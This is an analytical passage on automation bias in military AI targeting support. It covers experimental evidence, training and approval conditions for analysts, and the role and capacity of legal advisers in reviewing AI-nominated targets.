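Much of the experimental evidence on military tasks comes from one simple test. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave it to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

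After receiving AI advice, people with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent probability of switching their answer. The probability peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI tend to trust it too much. This is weak evidence that a short introductory course could leave analysts more trusting than no course at all, because the researchers did not train anyone and switching is the right response when the advice is correct.

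In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds (20 of 516), and the civilians did so in 9 per cent (143 of 1,592).

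Those percentages make both groups look better than they were, because the totals include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues considered only wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. A reviewer needs these adjusted figures, since the human check matters most when the AI is wrong.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because they counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. Four of the nine possible versions of each round included AI advice, so 236 cadets playing five easier rounds should have received it about 524 times, which is close to the 516 rounds in the results. The "rejections" therefore seem to include rounds in which cadets had already given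 the right answer and had no reason to switch.

The cadets showed less automation bias than the civilians, which is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. In the practice rounds the civilians were right 52 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, while the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The statistical comparison adjusts for practice scores, but the cadets also took the test three years later than the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

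Cadets switched nearly twice as often when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. The researchers regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it does suggest that officers would use information about a tool's test record. But the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate, so the cadets were responding to a label. An analyst who hears only that lawyers have approved a tool might trust it too much in the same way. It would be safer to give analysts the tool's error rates for the place where they work.

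Cadets are a reasonable stand-in for newly commissioned officers, but a weaker one for experienced intelligence analysts. The task is a bigger limitation. Participants in the easier rounds could see everything they needed to find the right answer, whereas an analyst checking whether a man belongs to an armed group may never learn the truth. The cadets also had no quota to meet and no commander waiting for an answer, and the test could not measure errors of omission. A reviewer should not use 8 per cent as an estimate of how often targeting staff will accept bad advice. The method is still worth copying, because recording people's own judgement before they see the software's output shows what the output changed.

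### Experts and the value of a second opinion

A study of medical experts provides better evidence about experienced people doing their own work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI suggestions at least two weeks later. They assessed half the images under time pressure.

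The AI's suggestions improved the experts' accuracy overall, but about 7 per cent of the time a wrong suggestion led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI. Some earlier studies found that time pressure increased reliance on automation, while others found that it reduced it.

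Estimating tumour cells is more like estimating how many people are in a building than telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, so the size of the errors matters as well as their number. The study had only 28 participants and covered one medical task, so its figures cannot be applied to military use, but it does show that expertise alone does not remove the problem.

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cautions that the word "support" assumes that these tools help their users. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested a similar assumption by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than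 people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. For tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, this second gap was 0.27.

The result depended on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination was worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments shows the pattern:

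| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. In the experiments, showing users an explanation or the AI's confidence level made no significant difference on average. AI has improved greatly since then, so it may now be better than the person at many more tasks.

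These findings do not justify removing the analyst. The experiments measured performance on narrow tasks, while someone who authorises an attack must also judge proportionality and respond to new information. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, whereas an analyst can telephone a patrol or consult a source the software lacks. The results do give reason to doubt the value of a second look at the same data. A reviewer who relies on a human check should require evidence from another source and find out how well the analysts perform without the tool.

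### How long people reportedly spent on Lavender's recommendations

An intelligence source told +972 that checking each person Lavender flagged took about 20 seconds, the best-known figure for checking time in a real war. The Israeli military says its directives require analysts to verify targets independently.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted, but do not give another figure for how long checks took. The accounts may partly describe different stages, since one person could spend 20 seconds accepting a name and others could spend hours planning the attack.

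One person could check 200 names in 67 minutes at 20 seconds each, but would need 67 hours at 20 minutes each. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm that a target is male, but not to compare his phone records with another source. A reviewer with access to the system could settle the dispute by examining logs of how long each file was open and what the analyst consulted.

The remedy depends on which account is right. If analysts had too little time, a reviewer could require longer checks. If commanders accepted weak evidence, longer checks would change little unless the reviewer also raised the confidence threshold. Mitt Regan, writing for the Lieber Institute, also reports criticism that a directive to strike as many targets as possible as quickly as possible left people less able to consider all the evidence. If so, the reviewer would have to examine the orders as well as the analysts'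 training.

### Turning training into conditions of approval

Published commitments on training are general. A political declaration on responsible military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, says states should train people who use or approve the use of these systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. A May 2025 draft from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons likewise calls for measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias, but neither passage sets a pass mark.

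The most detailed guidance is the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that the University of Southern Denmark published in collaboration with SIPRI. The project drew on 49 participants with technical, military, legal and political expertise. The toolkit defines human agency as the capacity to understand and foresee a system's effects, decide on suitable action in time, and act in a way that can affect how the system is used.

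The project recommends continuous training in checking outputs against other sources, practice with system failures and ambiguous cases, and retraining when a system changes. It also recommends that testers check whether users understand the interface as well as whether the technology works. During operations, it suggests slowing the pace or having several operators review a targeting decision. It states that the precise training measures depend on each organisation's resources and that its practices are not legal obligations.

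A reviewer would have to turn this advice into conditions that someone can check. The figures below are illustrations, not legal minimums:

| Subject | Possible condition | Closest published guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the tool | Only analysts who have passed the exercise can log in to approve nominations | The political declaration calls for training but does not require a test |
| Exercise | Each analyst rejects at least 16 of 20 planted errors and keeps at least 90 per cent of correct nominations, at the normal workload | AutoPractices Project recommends practice with failures, without a pass mark |
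| Checking time | Analysts take at least as long per file as they needed to pass, and record an independent source | AutoPractices Project recommends ways to slow down, without a minimum time |
| Refresher | Analysts repeat the exercise every three months, and after any update that changes the display or the typical errors | AutoPractices Project recommends continuous training, without an interval |
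| Replacement staff | New analysts work under supervision and do not count towards the unit's capacity until they pass | AutoPractices Project has no staffing rule |

The number of planted errors affects how well the exercise separates strong analysts from weak ones. An analyst who normally catches 60 per cent of errors would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching at least 16 out of 20, while one who catches 90 per cent would have a 96 per cent chance. With only five errors and a pass mark of four, the weaker analyst would pass about a third of the time. The rule on correct nominations prevents an analyst from passing by rejecting everything.

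Analysts who know that an exercise contains 20 errors will look for them more carefully than usual. If the tool is normally wrong once in 20 nominations, an exercise with 20 errors at that rate would need 400 files, or 200 hours of work at half an hour per file. Adding a few false files to each analyst's ordinary work over several months would take fewer extra hours. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The software would have to withdraw each false file as soon as the analyst decided on it, so that it could never reach anyone planning an attack.

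Analysts can easily evade a minimum checking time by leaving a file open and doing something else, so the condition also requires an independent source. The refresher interval is a guess, because none of these experiments measured how quickly the effects of training fade. The unit should adjust the interval using its own scores. If analysts catch 18 of 20 errors after training, 17 after three months and 13 after six, a six-month interval is too long. Bode argues that cross-checking also helps people keep their skills. Analysts could assess some files without the tool for the same reason.

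Staff turnover can undermine an approval even if the software stays the same. If a unit loses four of its ten qualified analysts but still accepts as many nominations, the time available for each check falls from 30 minutes to 18. The software could prevent this by limiting nominations based on how many qualified analysts are logged in.

### Whether training survives a war

User training is one of the easier conditions for a state to enforce. A ministry may be unable to inspect a supplier's training data, but it decides which of its own staff receive a login. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that organisations can make progress against automation bias, although mishaps remain possible, especially when users are under stress.

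Bode (2025) warns in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that automation bias increases under high pressure, and that the human who approves a decision can become "ornamental". Greipl argues in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that time limits and other restrictions meant to make people think critically may help but are unlikely to be enough. She wants safeguards throughout a system's life, because its assumptions can influence users without their noticing.

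Training individuals also cannot correct bad procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not a biased operator. Horowitz and Kahn cite two 2003 accidents involving the Patriot missile system, in which three people died. An error in an automated aid contributed, but so did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A reviewer who examined only the operators' certificates would miss such a practice.

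Armed forces sometimes create the time pressure themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites Project ASGARD, a prototype targeting system that the British army tried out in Estonia in 2025. The army presented it as cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that if a force chooses to use AI in a way that leaves less time for checking, it cannot use the lack of time to excuse missed precautions. The organisation wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have adopted stronger safeguards.

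This argument is persuasive when the target will still be there tomorrow, but less so when a rocket launcher is about to fire and delay could lead to deaths. A reviewer could approve a shorter check for weapons that pose an immediate threat and require the full check for buildings and people at home. Analysts would have to pass a separate exercise at the faster pace. At the 2023 panel, Neil Davison of the ICRC asked whether the laws of war limit how fast such systems can be used. The laws do not specify a number of minutes, but the duty to take feasible precautions can rule out a pace that makes those precautions impossible.

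A reviewer can reasonably rely on a human check if its results are recent and come from conditions close to those of the operation. The approval should also specify what happens when the unit can no longer meet the approval's conditions. If commanders can override the limit on nominations when fighting is heaviest, the software should record each override, and the reviewer should treat frequent overrides as part of the tool's expected use.

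## Legal advisers as part of the reviewed system

A military lawyer may also look at a recommendation after analysts have approved it and before a commander acts on it. Some lawyers treat this adviser as a safeguard inside the system and think a legal review should examine the adviser like any other safeguard. Others think an adviser's opinion can sometimes replace the review.

### What Article 82 requires

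Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available "when necessary" to commanders "at the appropriate level". The advisers explain how the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol apply and how to teach them to the troops. According to the ICRC's 2021 factsheet *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, the duty is also customary law and covers civil wars as well as wars between states. The United States rejects much of the Protocol but accepts this article.

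States have considerable freedom in how they comply with Article 82. Dinstein (2021) writes in *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict* that armies once thought advisers were best placed at the headquarters of a division or larger unit, but increasingly post them to brigades. Article 82 does not set a number of advisers or require a lawyer to see every attack. A force could therefore comply even if no lawyer saw most of the targets its targeting tool nominated.

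An adviser judges whether a particular attack would be lawful, while a reviewer judges whether the force can lawfully use a capability in the normal or expected way. Suppose a tool tends to mistake walled schools for barracks. A reviewer with test results for 60 schools can see that it marked 15 of them as military. An adviser with only the file on one target sees a walled compound with vehicles outside and has no reason to suspect a pattern of errors. But only the adviser can ask whether anyone has watched the compound this week.

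The same lawyer can review weapons and advise on operations at different times, and the ICRC notes that advisers may help with Article 36 reviews. In a 2012 statement quoted by CCDCOE, the United States described its own practice as having at least two stages. Lawyers evaluate each new weapon, then review each operation that uses it. Advisory software that the Pentagon does not class as a weapon skips the first stage, so the operation's legal adviser may be the first lawyer to consider it.

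### An adviser's opinion in place of a review

The best authority for relying on advisers is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the expert study of cyber operations. Most of its experts, whom Buchan quotes, concluded that a state may rely on the opinion of the relevant commander's legal adviser without a formal review.

This view makes sense for a cyber tool built for a single operation, because the adviser on that operation considers much the same facts as a reviewer would. Drawing on experience of advising commanders, Brown and Metcalf (2014) conclude in *Easier Said than Done* that treating every cyber technique as a weapon is impractical. But even Germany, which reviews cyber tools alongside operational planning, regards the legal review and the duty to take precautions as separate requirements that may overlap.

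The scope of the majority view is less clear. CCDCOE reports it when discussing what all states must do before using a cyber weapon, and calls the matter unsettled. It says separately that parties to the Protocol "must conduct a legal review". On that reading, the view helps the United States more than it helps Australia or the United Kingdom. Buchan, however, cites it to support the point that even battlefield commanders can carry out Article 36 reviews, probably with their advisers.

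The two readings are compatible if the adviser assesses the tool's expected use. Article 36 prescribes no procedure, so a brigade lawyer's written opinion on that use could count as a review. An opinion that a particular strike is lawful could not count as one, because it does not determine whether using the tool would be unlawful in other circumstances.

Buchan doubts that lawyers in the field can do this for complex AI. They may lack the technical knowledge, and he thinks some of the law may also be beyond them. For example, a tool that ranks suspects using a whole population's phone records raises the questions of whether the right to privacy applies abroad and how far a state may restrict it during hostilities. Buchan suggests that accurate answers may require "back-room assessments by diverse teams" of international lawyers.

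His doubt is well founded for a new model, although a headquarters will not necessarily solve the technical problem. Goussac and Liivoja argue in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that opaque AI makes the work harder for reviewers before operations and for advisers during them. Reviewers' main advantages over advisers are time and access to engineers.

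Two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, propose a compromise in their Lieber Institute post on reviews at the tactical edge. Unit legal advisers would conduct preliminary reviews, and more senior lawyers would give final approval as a system matured. A brigade's lawyer could draft the review while soldiers were still experimenting with the tool, and would see how they used it. But the same lawyer might later have to advise on strikes that depend on a tool he or she had endorsed. Different lawyers should probably review the tool and advise on the strikes.

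### How conditions reach advisers

Experts said in Sydney in March 2023 that users and legal advisers must understand a system's approval. The examples they gave, which Buchan quotes, were the operational conditions, the command arrangements, the threat, and any restrictions the reviewer imposed. With this information, an adviser can tell whether a new situation calls for another review or only for advice on the operation.

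Suppose a reviewer has approved a tool for finding artillery, and a commander wants to use it to find drone workshops. An adviser who knows the terms of the approval will refer the new use back to the reviewer, since workshops look like ordinary garages and nobody has tested the tool on them. If the adviser knows only that the tool "passed legal", they may go straight to asking whether the first workshop is a lawful target.

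States often classify their reviews, so the adviser may never see the original document. Someone has to translate its conditions into papers and settings that the unit uses:

- Rules of engagement can turn a condition into an order, for example by forbidding use of the tool against buildings in towns.
- Operating procedures can set out the steps, such as who finds the second source and where they record it.
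- Software settings can block a nomination that breaks a limit.
- A one-page briefing note can give the adviser the approved version, uses and places, the known errors, and a telephone number for the reviewer.

The briefing note is the least familiar of these and perhaps the most useful, because the other three give instructions without explaining the risks behind them. An adviser who knows why a reviewer excluded towns can recognise that a crowded refugee camp poses the same problem.

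Settings need particular care because they can fall out of date. If a commander tightens the rules of engagement on Monday and nobody changes the software until Thursday, the tool will nominate targets under the old rules for three days. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), by Captain Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, recommends that units routinely check the tool's inputs and specify who may approve changes to no-strike lists, civilian-harm settings and limits taken from the rules of engagement. The unit's legal adviser should at least be notified of each change.

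### What advisers need to see

An adviser who receives only a name, a location and a score cannot give much of an opinion. The file should contain at least the following:

| Information | What the adviser can do with it |
|---|---|
| Sources | Notice that three reports all come from the same intercepted call |
| Age of the data | Ask for a fresh look if the latest image is two months old |
| Confidence | Compare the score with how often similar nominations in this area proved right |
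| Contrary evidence | See what the analysts or the software found that points to a civilian |
| Tool version | Confirm that the reviewer's approval covers it |

The age of the data matters because a target's status can change. Ezekannagha notes that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual lists reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals among the possible precautions. On 28 February 2026, a strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare 2026) cites a New York Times report that an investigation had found the United States responsible. Only the target file could show whether software nominated the site, how old the information was and whether a lawyer saw it.

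Confidence scores are easy to misread. A score of 90 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten such nominations are right, and even a reliable probability would not settle whether an attack was lawful. Human Rights Watch warns that states may come to treat probabilistic outputs "as substitutes for legal assessment".

The adviser also needs some independence from the tool. Air Force Times reports that Maven uses Claude to draft a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who starts from that draft is reading the system's argument for its own recommendation. The pressure to accept such help is understandable. *Autonomous Weapons Need Autonomous Lawyers*, a 2019 article from the U.S. Air Force JAG Corps, predicted that human advisers would struggle to keep up without AI. Software that searches a no-strike list saves time at little risk. A finished legal conclusion carries more risk, so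 a reviewer could require the adviser to record a view of the evidence before opening the draft.

Published commitments do not clearly give legal advisers all this. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) quotes the non-binding political declaration on military AI, which says that data sources and documentation should be auditable by "relevant defense personnel". That could reasonably include legal advisers. But the declaration's passage on training covers people who "use or approve the use" of AI, and a lawyer who only advises arguably does neither.

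### Authority to stop an attack

Dinstein says advisers need enough rank and experience, access to the commander, and some distance from the ordinary chain of command. They should also be able to object without waiting for the commander to ask.

The effect of a lawyer's objection varies. ICRC guidance leaves the decision and the responsibility with the commander. Hvylya's *The Ultimate Lawyer Is the Commander*, relaying a report in The Economist, says that US lawyers help review targets but have no veto. A former American commander explained that the lawyer describes a strike's consequences but does not forbid it. Dinstein calls Israel a unique exception because its military lawyers can in practice veto commanders.

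Career incentives may weaken a legal adviser's objection even where the rules protect it. Cohen (2025), a US Army officer, describes a tension between ethically hazardous situations and military lawyers' hopes of promotion. A reviewer cannot remove that tension, but can ask for a rule requiring commanders who override an adviser to record their reasons and inform a superior.

Dinstein argues that a court should not convict a commander of a war crime if the commander relied in good faith on legal advice that was not manifestly wrong. If he is right, a lawyer's hurried approval could protect the commander from prosecution while doing little to protect civilians. The adviser might be charged as an accomplice, but that risk does not give the adviser more time to consider the advice. This is another reason to examine the adviser's work closely.

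### Capacity

Suppose four advisers face 40 nominations an hour. Each adviser gets ten, which leaves six minutes per nomination if they do no other work. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the team can properly check 16 nominations an hour and must rush or skip the other 24.

Allowing six minutes per file would be inadequate even if each check took exactly that long, because the team would have no slack. If one adviser left for an hour to deal with a question about prisoners, ten files would pile up, and the team could never clear them while nominations continued at the same rate. A limit of 30 nominations an hour would let three advisers keep up while the fourth was away.

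The pace in the example is realistic. The Bloomberg Law article *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, or about 42 an hour. Lawyers may have checked many of these targets weeks earlier, so this rate does not show that they had only minutes for each one. They have the least time for targets that emerge during the fighting.

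Assigning legal advisers by staff headcount would make the shortage worse. CSET reports that an American corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. At one lawyer for every 100 staff, the 2003 team would have had 20 lawyers and the newer team the equivalent of one-fifth of a lawyer, for the same amount of targeting. The reviewer should tie the number of advisers to the number of target nominations.

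In some attacks, legal advisers cannot check each target. When enemy guns have just fired and are about to move, for example, the unit may have minutes to fire back. Ezekannagha points out that the law tolerates fewer precautions in such cases if commanders act in good faith. Before the attack, an adviser can still help write the commander's guidance on which targets to attack and with what. A reviewer should give credit for that earlier work, but not for a check on every attack.

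### Legal advisers in Israeli target approval

Israeli descriptions of the process present legal advisers as an important safeguard. In these accounts, the military uses AI systems only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage of targeting, and later stages include corroboration and review by legal advisers, who verify the factual claims as well as the legality of an attack. If the advisers have the practical veto that Dinstein describes, their review would be a stronger check than the American one.

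Outsiders cannot verify how the legal review works. They do not know what share of nominations reached a lawyer, how long each review took, or whether the lawyer saw the underlying intelligence or only a summary. They also do not know how often lawyers objected or what happened when they did. Intelligence staff made the reported 20-second checks of Lavender's recommendations at an earlier stage, so those checks are not evidence of how the lawyers worked.

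The answers matter more because published accounts conflict over whether Israel has a procedure for reviewing new weapons. If it does not, its operational advisers may be the only lawyers who have assessed these tools, and they would have done so one target at a time.

### Relying on a check that may be missing

Including legal advisers in the review makes it more realistic, because a reviewer who ignored them would overstate the danger of a tool in a headquarters where experienced lawyers regularly stop bad attacks. Including them also creates a risk that the reviewer will approve a weak tool by relying on a legal check that is formally required but has little effect in practice.

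Suppose four of the 40 nominations an hour are wrong. In a trial, advisers have 15 minutes per file and stop two of the four, so the reviewer expects two wrong approvals an hour, or 48 a day. In the war, advisers have six minutes per file and stop only one. For 12 hours each night, the unit has a single lawyer on call, who sees none of the files. The unit now makes 84 wrong approvals a day, although the software performs as it did in the trial.

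Operational lawyers and headquarters officials can also each assume that the other has done the legal work. Ezekannagha's analysis of Maven and TITAN, the Army's targeting ground station, assumes that both have passed the Pentagon's policy and review processes, which is a reasonable way to limit an article. But Michael Meier, the Army's law-of-war adviser, concluded in 2022 that TITAN needed no weapons review, though the Army may have reviewed it since. An operational lawyer who made the same assumption without checking could be relying on a review that never took place, while officials at headquarters relied on the operational lawyer.

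A reviewer can reduce this risk by first calculating the results without the adviser. If those results are acceptable, the adviser is an additional protection and an occasional absence matters less. If not, the approval should require the software to hold every nomination until an adviser has examined the file. In that case, the reviewer should also count only the errors that advisers caught in trials at the planned staffing and pace.

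The trials should separate factual mistakes from legal ones. A lawyer is well placed to notice that a file has no estimate of civilian harm or treats a fighter's brother as a fighter, but may have no way of knowing that the software has matched a telephone to the wrong man. The experiments on automation bias with cadets, civilians and pathologists did not measure how often military lawyers catch either kind of mistake.

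Advisers can also help the reviewer after approval if someone collects their objections. A lawyer who rejects three files in a month because the tool mistook schools for barracks may attribute the errors to chance. A reviewer who received three such objections from each of ten headquarters would have 30 cases and good grounds to suspend the approval.
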